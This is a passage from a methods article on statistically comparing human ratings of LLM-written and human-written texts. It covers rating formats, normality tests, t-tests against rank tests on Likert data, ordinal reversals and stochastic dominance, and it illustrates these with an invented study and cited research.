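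Separate tasks cost more because the same raters or new ones have to read the texts for each task. If the invented team wanted relevance, clarity and informativeness rated by three separate groups of 60 raters, it would pay $900 instead of $300, before platform fees. A cheaper compromise is to ask all the questions together but vary their order between raters, which spreads the influence of earlier questions on later ones evenly but does not remove it. Each rater should keep one order throughout, to avoid clicking on the wrong scale out of habit.

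Asking only for overall quality would avoid the problem but leave raters to decide what counts. Gienapp and colleagues cite research in which overall judgements gave too little weight to factual accuracy and consistency. Researchers who also want an overall rating can ask for it last, so that it does not influence the specific ones.

### Alternatives to rating one text at a time

Researchers can also ask raters to compare texts, or offer a finer scale.

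| Format | What the rater does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Single-text rating | Scores one text on a few labelled points | Some raters are stricter than others |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two texts | The result doesn't show whether either text is good |
| Ranking | Puts several texts in order | The task gets harder with each added text |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst of a small set, often four | A study of two sources has only two texts per prompt |
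| Slider | Places one text on a line, for example from 0 to 100 | Raters differ in how much of the line they use |
| Magnitude estimation | Scores a text in proportion to a reference text, so one that is twice as clear gets twice the score | Raters may find proportions of clarity hard to judge |

Several studies favour the other formats over ordinary rating scales. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), magnitude estimation with a reference text gave more reliable ratings than either a Likert scale or best-worst scaling. Van der Lee and colleagues cite further studies in which rankings were more consistent than Likert ratings, but note that these comparisons mostly used a single Likert item for each quality, and that nobody had tested whether using several items would remove this difference.

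Popp and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits in Germany, compared six ways to evaluate answers from four models. The four scoring methods were direct ratings on a five-point scale, yes-or-no agreement, pairwise choice and best-worst scaling. The other two methods, interviews and written comments, collected opinions. All the answers responded to one question about listening tests, using a short passage from the institute's internal website. The researchers picked one good and one bad answer from each model. A different group of five people used each scoring method, and all 20 were also interviewed and could write comments.

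GPT-4 came first under all four scoring methods, but the order of the other three models changed. The paper's text ranks Mistral-7B last every time, but Mistral came second in the paper's best-worst scores, with −6 points against −15 for Llama-2-70B and −23 for Luminous Base. On direct ratings these three models averaged between 2.72 and 2.89, and five raters could not reliably separate them. The choice of answers also affected the result. GPT-4's two answers scored 3.98 and 3.90, and the best answer from each of the other three models scored higher than both. GPT-4 won because it had no very bad answer, whereas Luminous scored 4.22 with its good answer and 1.40 with its bad one, which consisted of a colon and the letters A to E.

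The researchers estimated that direct ratings would be the cheapest way to compare the models, at €169 in payments to raters against €3,673 for pairwise choice. Direct ratings took less time, 26 minutes against 61 for the 28 pairwise comparisons, and were estimated to need fewer raters, 32 against 299. The researchers derived these numbers of raters from the effects they saw with five people per method, so the size of the cost gap is very uncertain.

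The interviews are more informative. Two of the five people who gave yes-or-no judgements wanted something in between, such as "partly true". Three of the five who made pairwise choices found the task tedious or exhausting. Many participants needed a supervisor's help to understand what they had to do. Online raters have nobody to ask, which makes a pilot even more useful.

**Pairs against single texts.** The much larger study by Gienapp and colleagues covered 65 search queries, each with a human answer and a GPT-4o answer in three formats: a bulleted list, an essay and a news article. Crowdworkers on Prolific saw two answers to the same query and compared them on seven dimensions, with questions such as which answer "explains things more in detail". Five workers judged each of the 1,352 pairs, giving 47,320 judgements in total. For comparison, other workers rated 47 of the answers one at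 a time.

Alpha for the pairwise judgements averaged 0.19 at first. The researchers then used software to estimate each worker's competence and removed about the lowest quarter of workers, which raised alpha to 0.41. The same correction gave an alpha of 0.21 for single-text ratings. It may have removed some unusual opinions along with the careless raters, but the researchers applied it to both formats, so the difference still favours pairs. The evidence from the single-text trial is weaker because the trial was small.

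The gap is also a weaker argument against single-text ratings than it seems. Alpha falls when some raters are stricter than others. Choosing between two texts removes that difference, but strictness also cancels out in the invented team's counterbalanced plan. The low alpha would matter more if the team wanted to know exactly how clear each answer is.

Pairwise choice requires more judgments when there are many texts to compare, since six answers to a query form 15 pairs. With only two sources, each prompt has a single pair, so the hypothetical team could show both answers to a question side by side. It still uses single-text ratings, because a preference between two texts would not show whether the website's readers find either of them easy to understand.

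## Do the ratings have to be normally distributed?

A t-test can give accurate p-values for ratings on a five-point scale, even though such ratings never follow a normal distribution, the symmetric bell-shaped curve. Many guides would still tell the invented team to check whether its 600 ratings are normally distributed before running the test.

### The usual routine

Researchers most often check for normality with a Shapiro-Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the data come from a normal distribution. *The Reel Deal* (2025), which compared short educational videos generated with an LLM to traditional long ones, ran the test on each group. If both p-values were above 0.05, it used a t-test. Otherwise it used the Mann-Whitney test, a rank test that relies only on the order of the scores.

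*Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) applied the same routine to paired data. Fourteen participants each scored two versions of a tool, and the researchers ran the Shapiro-Wilk test on the 14 differences between the paired scores. If the p-value was at least 0.05, they used a paired t-test. Otherwise, they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences.

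Some researchers check normality with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead of Shapiro-Wilk. *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication* did so when comparing answers by ChatGPT and by gastroenterologists on a five-point scale, and chose Mann-Whitney based on the result. Testing for normality before choosing a test is still standard advice, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends it along with a plot of the data.

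### What Shapiro-Wilk measures

The test sorts the data from lowest to highest and compares them with the values one would expect at each position in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. The result is a number called W:

W = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)² / (sum of squared distances of the data from their mean)

Here x₁ is the lowest value and xₙ the highest, and the weights a₁ to aₙ come from the expected normal values. W is close to 1 when the sorted data have a nearly linear relationship with the expected normal values. The further W falls below 1, the lower the p-value.

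A rating on a five-point scale can only be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, whereas a normally distributed variable can take any value, such as 3.27 or −40. The null hypothesis of a normality test, that the ratings come from a normal distribution, is therefore always false, and the p-value mostly depends on how many ratings the researchers collected.

For example, a sample of 20 ratings in the same proportions as the 300 invented human ratings has one 1, three 2s, six 3s, seven 4s and three 5s. Its W is about 0.92 and its p-value about 0.09, so it passes the Shapiro-Wilk test. With 40 ratings in the same proportions, W hardly changes but p falls below 0.01. With all 300, p is far below 0.001. A researcher who follows the routine would treat the 20 ratings as normal and the 300 as non-normal, although both have the same shape.

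The same happens with real data. *Against normality testing* (Frumento, 2023) ran the Shapiro-Wilk test on 292 variables from data sets that come with R. The test rejected normality for 24% of the variables with 30 or fewer observations and for 72% of those with more than 50. None of the 14 variables with more than 250 observations passed.

The Shapiro-Wilk test often misses non-normal data in small studies, where they can distort a t-test, and almost always detects them in large studies, where they rarely matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that 11 of 12 groups of ten test scores passed, but rightly cautions that passing does not confirm normality with so few scores.

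### What the t-test needs

A t-test's p-value is accurate only if the difference in means is roughly normally distributed across repetitions of the study. The individual ratings can have almost any distribution. For paired data, the mean of the differences has to be roughly normal.

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, reviewed 25 statistics books and found that only two said the mean has to be normally distributed. Five said that paired data require the scores themselves to be normally distributed.

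Means are much closer to normally distributed than the data they are calculated from because of the central limit theorem. By this theorem, the mean of independent observations approaches a normal distribution as their number grows, whatever the distribution of the observations, as long as their variance is finite. Ratings from 1 to 5 always have a finite variance.

Skewness, a measure of asymmetry, shows how fast this happens. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and negative when a long tail points towards low values. The skewness of a mean of n independent observations is the skewness of one observation divided by √n. The table applies this formula to the invented model ratings and to a hypothetical study with a severe ceiling effect, in which 90% of ratings are 5s and the rest are 4s.

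| Independent ratings averaged | Skewness, invented model ratings | Skewness, 90% of ratings at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.57 | −2.67 |
| 5 | −0.26 | −1.19 |
| 30 | −0.10 | −0.49 |
| 300 | −0.03 | −0.15 |

The 300 model ratings are clustered in 30 texts, so it is safer to use the row for 30, where the skewness is still slight.

Comparing two sources reduces the skewness further. Like the model ratings, the human ratings have a tail towards low values, with a skewness of −0.36, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels most of the asymmetry. The difference between a randomly chosen model rating and a randomly chosen human rating has a skewness of only −0.06. The non-normal ratings are therefore not a problem for a t-test on the invented data.

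### Where the theorem helps least

The right-hand column of the table shows the difficult case, with few texts and most ratings at the top of the scale. Suppose a study has five texts from each source, one rating per text, and the same 90% chance of a 5. All five ratings for a given source will be 5s in 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of studies. In about 35% of studies, all ten ratings will be 5s, so both variances are zero and t is zero divided by zero.

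Ratings of current models often cluster near the top of the scale. In *Assessing the Credibility of ChatGPT on Temporomandibular Disorders*, 115 people scored nine ChatGPT answers about jaw disorders from 1 to 5, and the averages ranged from 4.28 to 4.48.

Paired differences can also be badly skewed, for example when a model does slightly better than the human writer on most prompts but occasionally fails. Urbano simulated such data with a true mean difference of zero. With 50 pairs, the paired t-test's false positive rate was 5.4% at a skewness of 1, 7.5% at 3 and 9.8% at 5, instead of the intended 5%. With 500 pairs, it was only 5.8% even for the most skewed data. Differences limited to a few distinct values, like those between ratings, did not cause problems by themselves.

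The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the usual fallback, did much worse on the skewed data. At a skewness of 3, it rejected the null hypothesis in 32% of simulated studies with 50 pairs and in 99% of those with 500. To see why, suppose the model's answers are 0.2 points clearer than the human ones on 27 prompts and 1.8 points less clear on the other three. The average difference is zero, so t is zero too. But the signed-rank test gives a p-value of about 0.001, because it replaces the differences with ranks, which gives the three large ones much less weight. The signed-rank test would be a reasonable way to check whether the model usually does better, but a poor way to check whether it does better on average.

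### Simulations of ratings at the end of the scale

DeWees, Mazza and colleagues studied ratings that pile up in one category in *Investigation Into the Effects of Using Normal Distribution Theory Methodology* (*Value in Health*, 2020). They looked at patients' reports about their own health, where many people may choose the lowest category (a floor effect). A floor effect affects a t-test in the same way as a ceiling effect, because reversing the scale turns one into the other.

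They created artificial populations of Likert-type answers by sorting values from standard continuous distributions into categories. In the first part of the study, they drew samples of 5 to 150 answers. For most of the populations, the distribution of the sample means quickly became close to normal as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true mean about 95% of the time.

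In the second part, the share of answers in the lowest category ranged from about 40% to 90%. The researchers compared the 90% population with each of the others, using both a t-test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test (also called Mann-Whitney). The t-test kept acceptable error rates and had more statistical power, so it detected real differences more often. They concluded that researchers can use t-tests on such data "with few restrictions".

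The result is reassuring about the shape of ratings, although the first part found quick convergence for most distributions, not all. But the simulated answers were independent, whereas the invented team's ratings are clustered. Clustering affects the team's t far more than the shape of the ratings does, and a normality test does not detect it.

### Choosing a test by testing first

If researchers run Shapiro-Wilk first to choose a test, their choice depends on the same data they then use to compare the groups. Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) simulated the consequences in *To test or not to test*. They drew both samples in each pair from the same distribution, with 10 to 50 observations per sample. One of the distributions was exponential, which is strongly skewed, with many low values and a long tail of high ones.

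They ran the t-test on pairs of exponential samples with 30 observations each. The false positive rate was 4.7% across all pairs, but 15.3% across only the pairs in which both samples had passed Shapiro-Wilk at the 0.05 level. They also tried a single Shapiro-Wilk test on the combined residuals, which are the differences between each observation and its group's mean. Among the pairs that passed, the t-test gave 61% false positives.

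The normality check made matters worse because the rare samples from an exponential population that pass it are poor representatives of that population. The rank test had a similar problem with normal data. In small samples that failed the check by chance, its false positive rate was as high as 15%.

However, researchers don't normally keep drawing samples until one passes. What matters in practice is the error rate of the whole procedure, which averages over both outcomes of the check. Suppose that 1% of pairs pass, and take the rates for exponential samples of 30:

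overall false positive rate = 0.01 × 0.153 + 0.99 × 0.050 ≈ 0.051

When researchers use a normality test to decide whether to run a t-test, the t-test's false-positive rate is far off only in cases where they would rarely end up using it. The overall false-positive rate stayed between 4.7% and 5.6% in all the settings that Rochon and colleagues simulated. They concluded that testing for normality first is formally incorrect and unnecessary, but does little harm.

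The check can still lead researchers to the weaker test. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023), in *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, simulated groups of 20 and 30 observations whose true means differed. With exponential data, the t-test missed the difference in 34% of trials and Mann-Whitney in 49%. The two-stage procedure missed it in 48%, because Shapiro-Wilk usually rejected normality and the procedure then used Mann-Whitney. With heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are common, the t-test was weaker, missing the difference in 41% of trials, against 26% for Mann-Whitney and 27% for the two-stage procedure.

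Even when the data come from the same kind of distribution, the better test depends on how the groups differ. When Frumento shifted an exponential distribution up by half a standard deviation, the rank test had much more power than the t-test (69% against 44%, with 25 observations per group). When Rochon and colleagues doubled the mean and spread of an exponential distribution together, the t-test had more power (72% against 61%, with 30 per group). A normality test measures the shape of the data, so it can't determine which test is better.

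Shamsudheen and Hennig are more favourable to two-stage testing than Frumento, who wants researchers to stop testing normality altogether. They say the combined procedure can perform almost as well as the better of its two tests, and occasionally better than both, though its false positive rate is slightly higher (up to 5.3% in their example). They warn more strongly against choosing freely between tests after seeing the results. If a team runs both a t-test and a rank test and reports whichever looks better, the error rate is unknown.

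The routine also makes results harder to compare. *CoWriter* (2026) tested a writing tool with 14 participants and chose tests by skewness and kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). The quality about publishing documents had a skewness of 2.28 and received a signed-rank test, while the other qualities received paired t-tests. The two tests evaluate somewhat different hypotheses, so their p-values are not directly comparable.

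### Plot the ratings and fix the analysis in advance

A plot of how many ratings fell into each category is more useful than a normality test. The invented team draws one bar for each source and divides it by these percentages:

| Source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 5% | 15% | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Model texts | 3% | 10% | 25% | 39% | 23% |

The ratings for both sources have a single peak at 4, with no ceiling effect. The model's advantage comes from fewer ratings of 1 to 3 and more of 4 and 5, so it does not depend on a few extreme ratings.

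A plot also shows when raters are divided, which an average can hide. In *Assessing ChatGPT vs. evidence-based online responses for polycystic ovary syndrome self-management*, healthcare professionals scored answers to patients' questions. For three of the questions, plots of the scores had two peaks, especially for ChatGPT's answers, which suggests that the professionals disagreed about how to grade the answers.

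However, researchers should not choose a test by looking at plots. Shamsudheen and Hennig note that such judgements depend on who is looking and that other researchers cannot replicate them. It is better to choose the test before seeing the ratings, based on the study's design and question. *ChatGPT-4-Based Automated Preliminary Clinical Reporting in Myocardial Perfusion Imaging* used Likert ratings to compare ChatGPT's reports on heart scans with physicians' reports, and used the signed-rank test because the data were paired and ordinal.

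Researchers who change their planned analysis should also report the original one. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) preregistered t-tests for comparing ratings by people and by two language models. After Shapiro-Wilk tests rejected normality in every group, the paper used rank tests as its main analysis and reported the t-tests beside them. Both kinds of test led to the same conclusions about whether the ratings were below the middle of the scale.

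Before collecting the 600 ratings, the hypothetical team writes down one main analysis, which will account for shared raters, texts and prompts, and one simpler analysis as a check. It commits to reporting both, whatever the results, and does not include a normality test.

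## When does a t-test on ratings mislead?

The t-test in the invented study compares two averages, 3.40 for the human texts and 3.69 for the model's. Its p-value is still sound even though the ratings can take only five values. But the averages may be a poor summary of what raters thought, because averaging assumes equal steps between the answer options. Researchers have argued for decades about how much it matters if the steps are unequal.

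### Two positions on averaging

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurements as nominal, ordinal, interval or ratio and set out which statistics suit each level. Williams notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that most psychologists learn these rules, but many are unsure what they are based on and how strictly to follow them.

Jamieson (2004), in *Likert scales*, applied the rules to research on medical education. Two recent papers in the field had reported means and standard deviations of Likert ratings, and Jamieson complained that authors who do this seldom defend the assumption that the steps between ratings are equal. Jamieson advised reporting medians or the percentage of answers in each category, and using rank tests such as Mann-Whitney. Jamieson also repeated an earlier paper's argument that the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half",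 even if researchers give the two words numbers.

A median can also fall between two categories. In the invented study, exactly half of the 300 human ratings are 3 or lower and half are 4 or higher, so the usual rule puts the median at 3.5.

Carifio and Perla (2008), replying to Jamieson in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, argued that the sum of several related items behaves like interval data even if each item is ordinal, just as molecules have properties that their atoms lack. They also cited simulations where the F-test, which extends the t-test to more than two groups, gave sound results unless the groups' variances differed extremely. But their defence covers scales of about eight or more related items, and they wrote that researchers should only very rarely analyse a single item. The invented team analyses a single item, as do many comparisons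 of human and model texts.

Most researchers average their ratings. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) treated the ratings as interval data.

Researchers who study how people use computers are more divided. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) examined 94 papers from CHI 2024, the field's main conference. It counted 84 uses of a t-test on ordinal data and 95 of either the signed-rank test or Mann-Whitney.

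The signed-rank test was the most common two-group test, with 61 uses, although it also assumes equal steps between ratings. It ranks the differences between paired ratings, so a change from 1 to 2 counts the same as a change from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso therefore consider it unsuitable for strictly ordinal data. They attribute some of the confusion to researchers who treat "parametric" (assuming a distribution of a particular form) and "metric" (assuming equal steps) as the same thing.

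### Simulations that favour the t-test

De Winter and Dodou (2010), in *Five-Point Likert Items*, compared the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test on single items. They defined 14 populations of five-point ratings, from nearly all 5s to an even split between the extremes, and drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each of 98 combinations. They ran both tests on every pair, with groups of 10, 30 and 200 and some unequal groups.

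When both samples came from the same population, each test gave a false positive in close to 5% of trials. The highest rate was under 8%, for groups of 5 and 20 ratings from a population in which 90% of ratings were 5s. When the populations differed, the two tests usually detected the difference about equally often. Their detection rates differed by more than ten percentage points for only a few of the 98 combinations.

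The exceptions involved populations with ratings at both ends of the scale. The table gives three of the populations as percentages in each category.

| Population | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly middling | 1 | 4 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 3.54 |
| Divided, leaning high | 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 3.70 |
| Split in two | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 3.00 |

With 200 ratings from each of the first two populations, the t-test missed the difference in 71% of trials and Mann-Whitney in 9%. The averages are only 0.16 points apart, which is hard to detect when ratings vary so much. But a random rating from the divided population is higher than one from the middling population 49% of the time and lower 30% of the time, and Mann-Whitney is sensitive to that imbalance.

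Comparing the middling population with the one split in two gave the opposite result. The t-test missed the difference in 5% of trials, and Mann-Whitney missed it in 62%. The averages are 0.54 points apart, while wins and losses are closer to balanced, at 50% and 41%.

Simsek (2023), in *The power and type I error of Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney, Welch's t*, ran similar simulations with three single-peaked populations. With 100 ratings in each group, Mann-Whitney detected the difference in 87% of trials on average and the t-test in 86%. With groups of 6 and 24, Mann-Whitney detected it in 55% of trials and the t-test in about 44%. The invented team collects 300 ratings for each source, so it would lose little power by using a t-test.

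### How an average can reverse the order

Liddell and Kruschke showed that a t-test on ordinal data can detect a difference that does not exist, miss one that does, or put two groups in the wrong order.

Their argument starts from a latent variable, an unobserved continuous judgement that a rater sorts into the categories of the scale. Suppose a rater's impression of clarity can fall anywhere on a line, and the thresholds between the five categories are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. An impression of 3.8 becomes a 4, and impressions of 4.7 and 7 both become a 5.

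Suppose also that impressions of the human texts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 2, while impressions of the model texts have a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Raters on average find the human texts slightly clearer, but their impressions vary far more. The share of human texts that get a 5 is the share of impressions above 4.5:

P(5) = 1 − Φ((4.5 − 4.6) / 2) = 1 − Φ(−0.05) ≈ 0.52

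Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The same calculation for each category gives these percentages:

| Source | Latent mean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 4.6 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 52 | 4.02 |
| Model texts | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 54 | 42 | 4.38 |

The human texts have the higher latent mean, yet their average rating is 0.36 points lower. A human answer that a rater finds extremely clear can still only get a 5, while one that seems very unclear can get a 1 and pull the average down. With 300 independent ratings for each source, a t-test would give a t of about 4.6 in the model's favour. A Mann-Whitney test would also favour the model, but with a p-value of about 0.2.

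The same thresholds also produce the other two errors, false alarms and misses. If both sources had a latent mean of 4.4 and kept their different spreads, the average rating would be 3.91 for the human text and 4.38 for the model's, even though the latent means are equal. If the human latent mean were 5.35 and the model's stayed at 4.4, both average ratings would be 4.38, and a t-test would miss a latent difference of almost a full point. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* illustrates the same errors with four groups marked on a graph of observed mean against latent mean.

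Asking four clarity questions instead of one would not help if they all had the same thresholds. Each would have an expected average of 4.02 for the human texts and 4.38 for the model texts, and so would the four combined. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal items does not reduce the errors, which contradicts Carifio and Perla's defence of multi-item scales. Several items would reduce the distortion if their thresholds differed enough for some to separate good texts from excellent ones.

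The direction of a difference can also be right while its size is wrong. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) include distorted effect sizes among the problems. If the two sources have latent means of 5.0 and 5.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, the true effect size is 0.5. With the thresholds above, 69% and 84% of their ratings are 5s, and Cohen's d calculated from the ratings is only about 0.36.

Reversals also occur with real ratings. *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018), a blog post by one of the article's authors, compares star ratings of two films. A t-test gives strong evidence that one film is better, while an ordered-probit model, which assumes normally distributed latent judgements and estimates the thresholds between ratings, gives strong evidence for the other. A reader objected in the comments that the model gave the lower latent mean to the film with fewer 1s and more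 4s, which he would choose. The author replied that the latent mean is not the only guide to a film's quality, and that online film ratings are very hard to interpret because people choose whether to rate.

### Why the simulations disagree

"False positive" means something different in the two papers. De Winter and Dodou measured false positives only with samples from identical populations, where each category has the same percentage of ratings in both. Liddell and Kruschke's false alarms involve groups with the same latent mean but different spreads, so the percentages differ. In the example where both latent means are 4.4, the expected ratings are 3.91 and 4.38. A t-test that detects this gap has found a real difference in ratings, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the latent means differ.

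In de Winter and Dodou's simulations, the false positive rate stays near 5% however many ratings researchers collect. But in the example with equal latent means, a t-test would find a significant difference in a little under half of studies with 30 independent ratings per source and in nearly all studies with 300.

Simsek's simulations don't settle the question either, because they rarely included the unequal variances that cause the errors Liddell and Kruschke found. His populations had similar variances, and a test for unequal variances was not significant for 96% of the samples.

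Unequal spreads distort the averages by an amount that depends on where the ratings lie on the scale. The next table uses the same thresholds and gives both sources the same latent mean.

| Latent mean of both sources | Observed mean with a spread of 0.5 | Observed mean with a spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.34 |
| 4.0 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| 4.4 | 4.38 | 3.91 |

In the middle of the scale, high and low values are cut off equally, so the average stays correct. Near the top, only high values are cut off, which makes the average too low. A fourfold difference in spread is also extreme. With latent standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2 and a latent mean of 4.0, the false gap would be about 0.05 points, far too small to explain the 0.29 that the invented team found.

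A t-test may be more likely to mislead when comparing human and model texts than in most other comparisons. The human texts may vary more in clarity because several freelancers of varying skill may write them, while one model writes all the model texts. Current models also tend to score near the top of the scale. A team that sees both patterns in its ratings should not rely on averages alone.

### What the latent means depend on

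Defenders of averages can reply that latent means are no more observable than equal steps between ratings. In the worked example, the human texts have the higher latent mean because the assumed normal distribution puts many impressions far above 4.5. The ratings don't show how far above, since all of those impressions became 5s.

Suppose instead that the impressions behind each rating are spread evenly over a one-point interval, from 0.5 to 1.5 for a rating of 1 and from 4.5 to 5.5 for a rating of 5. The mean impression for each rating is then the rating itself, so the latent means equal the observed means of 4.02 and 4.38, and the model has the higher one. Both assumptions produce the same percentages of 1s to 5s, so collecting more ratings cannot show which is right.

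The normal assumption has some appeal, because impressions probably don't stop at a fixed point just above "very easy". But in this example it leads to a conclusion that a website editor might reasonably ignore. Raters gave 29% of the human texts a 3 or lower, against 4% of the model texts, but they also gave the human texts more 5s. An editor who wants to avoid confusing readers would choose the model, while one who wants as many excellent answers as possible would choose the human writers. Neither the latent mean nor the average rating can settle which aim matters more.

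Liddell and Kruschke's reversal therefore shows that the average can depend heavily on an assumption few researchers state, but not that the ordered-probit answer is correct.

### Averages and preferences

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, criticize averaging on different grounds. They ask when the source with the higher average rating is the one a rater prefers. They borrow the idea of utility from economics, where it means the benefit a person gets from something. Here it means how good a rater finds a text, so a source's average rating estimates the average utility of its texts.

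This estimate can fail even if a rater's categories are equally wide. In their model, utility runs from 0 to 5 and the rater rounds it up to a whole number, so a utility above 3 and up to 4 becomes a rating of 4. Rounding raises the ratings by different amounts for different texts. They prove that the average ratings reverse a rater's true preference if rounding favours the worse source by more than the true gap in average utility between the sources.

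For example, suppose every human answer has a utility of 3.9, which becomes a rating of 4. Half of the model's answers have a utility of 3.1, which also becomes a 4, and half have a utility of 4.1, which becomes a 5.

true averages: human 3.9, model 3.6

average ratings: human 4.0, model 4.5

Rounding adds 0.1 to the human average and 0.9 to the model's, which turns the model's deficit of 0.3 into a lead of 0.5. Rounding can never add more than one point to a text's score, so it can reverse the order only if the true averages are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that such small gaps are common, because new systems are often only slightly better than old ones.

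But the example depends on where the texts' utilities fall within the categories. If utilities are spread across each category, rounding adds about half a point to both averages, so the distortion mostly cancels when they are compared. With 30 varied answers from each source and 60 raters whose thresholds differ, rounding is unlikely to raise one source's average by as much as 0.29 points more than the other's. The risk is greater with few texts and near the top of the scale, where nearly all of one source's texts may fall into a single category.

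Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also question whether an average can represent preferences at all. A person may prefer a dependable writer to one who is better on average but occasionally produces something offensive, and that preference does not maximise average utility. Raters may also use different ranges of the same scale, but the team's counterbalanced plan removes most of this problem.

They tested their concern with stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They derived five preferences that raters ought to show from earlier research, such as preferring each model to the next smaller one. Averages on a five-point scale recovered two of the five, although the study was large enough to detect small differences. Their own method asks raters to read some of each source's output and then estimate how likely they are to prefer one source to the other. It recovered all five preferences.

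The five-to-two result is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems. The new method also lets raters compare sources directly and judge them as a whole, and either change could explain the improvement. One supposed failure of the five-point scale was that human stories scored significantly lower than stories by the largest GPT-3 model. The researchers thought this was probably wrong, partly because Clark and colleagues had found that people could not tell the two apart, but readers can prefer one kind of story without knowing who wrote it.

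### Polarised ratings

The rank test has looked safer so far, but it can also mislead. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf, et al., 2022) gives an invented example in which 100 first-year Marines and 100 first-year college students report how often they feel sad.

| Group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
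| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

On a sadness scale of 1 to 5, the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75. A t-test gives a t of about 4.2, and a Mann-Whitney test gives a p-value of about 0.001. Both results suggest that the students are sadder. But 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students, so a welfare officer who used either test to find the group with more people who are always sad would choose the wrong one.

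Schnuerch and colleagues argue that researchers should first check for stochastic dominance. One source dominates another if, at every cut-off on the scale, the share of its ratings above the cut-off is at least as large as the other's. Students have the larger share above the first three cut-offs but the smaller share above the last, so neither group is simply sadder, and a single number can't describe how they differ.

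According to the blog post *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, the problem is that knowing a 5 is better than a 4 is not enough to decide whether a few more 5s make up for a few more 1s. Averaging the ratings settles this by assuming equal steps between them. A rank test also settles it, by giving more weight to differences among common ratings than among rare ones, but researchers who use one may not notice that they have made a choice.

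The Mann-Whitney test can give circular results when it compares three sources in pairs. Suppose source A gets only 3s, source B gets 60% 4s and 40% 1s, and source C gets 30% 5s and 70% 2s. A random rating of B beats one of A 60% of the time, a rating of C beats one of B 58% of the time, and a rating of A beats one of C 70% of the time. A team that compared three models this way could therefore find no best one. Averages always give a consistent order, here A, C and B, though a team that valued 5s highly would not accept that order.

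### When a t-test does no harm

If one source dominates the other, the dispute over equal steps no longer affects which source is ahead. The difference in averages is the sum of the differences at the four cut-offs, each multiplied by the size of that step. In the invented study, the model has more ratings above every cut-off:

| Share of ratings | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
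| Human texts | 95% | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Model texts | 97% | 87% | 62% | 23% |

If s₁ to s₄ are the sizes of the steps from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5, then

gap = 0.02 s₁ + 0.07 s₂ + 0.12 s₃ + 0.08 s₄

With equal steps of 1, this is 0.29. Whatever the sizes of the steps, the gap stays positive, because no step from a lower category to a higher one can be negative. The worked reversal fails this check:

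gap = 0.06 s₁ + 0.15 s₂ + 0.26 s₃ − 0.10 s₄

Here the human texts score higher on average if the step from 4 to 5 is more than about 4.7 times as large as each of the other steps. A team with such data should report the full distribution of ratings and say that the result depends on how much better a 5 is than a 4.

Sample percentages are estimates, so dominance in the data may not hold for all the texts the sources could write. The invented model leads at the lowest cut-off because it received nine ratings of 1 against the other source's fifteen. Schnuerch and colleagues provide a free web tool that compares how well the data support four possibilities, including dominance and no difference. They also show that whether one source dominates does not depend on the shape researchers assume for the latent variable, but whether every threshold shifts by the same amount does.

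Dominance can fail as a safeguard in one case, when the two latent spreads differ greatly and most ratings are at the top of the scale. A normal model can then give the dominated source the higher latent mean by placing that source's impressions far beyond the last threshold. The team's ratings do not fit this case, since their standard deviations are similar (1.07 for the human texts and 1.03 for the model texts) and fewer than a quarter of the ratings for either source are 5s.

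A t-test on the averages is therefore reasonable when dominance holds, the spreads are similar and the ratings are not concentrated at one end of the scale. Equal numbers of ratings for each source also help, because unequal groups with unequal variances can produce false positives in the standard t-test. If researchers find a crossing pattern, a large difference in spread or a concentration of 5s, they should not use a t-test to decide which source is better, and switching to Mann-Whitney will not solve the problem.

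The size of the steps between ratings also barely affects the strength of the invented team's result. The naive t would remain 3.4 if the top step counted double, so that a 5 became a 6, and would be 3.3 if the bottom step did. By contrast, accounting for each text having ten ratings cut t from 3.4 to 1.8.

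## Which tests and models suit ordinal ratings?

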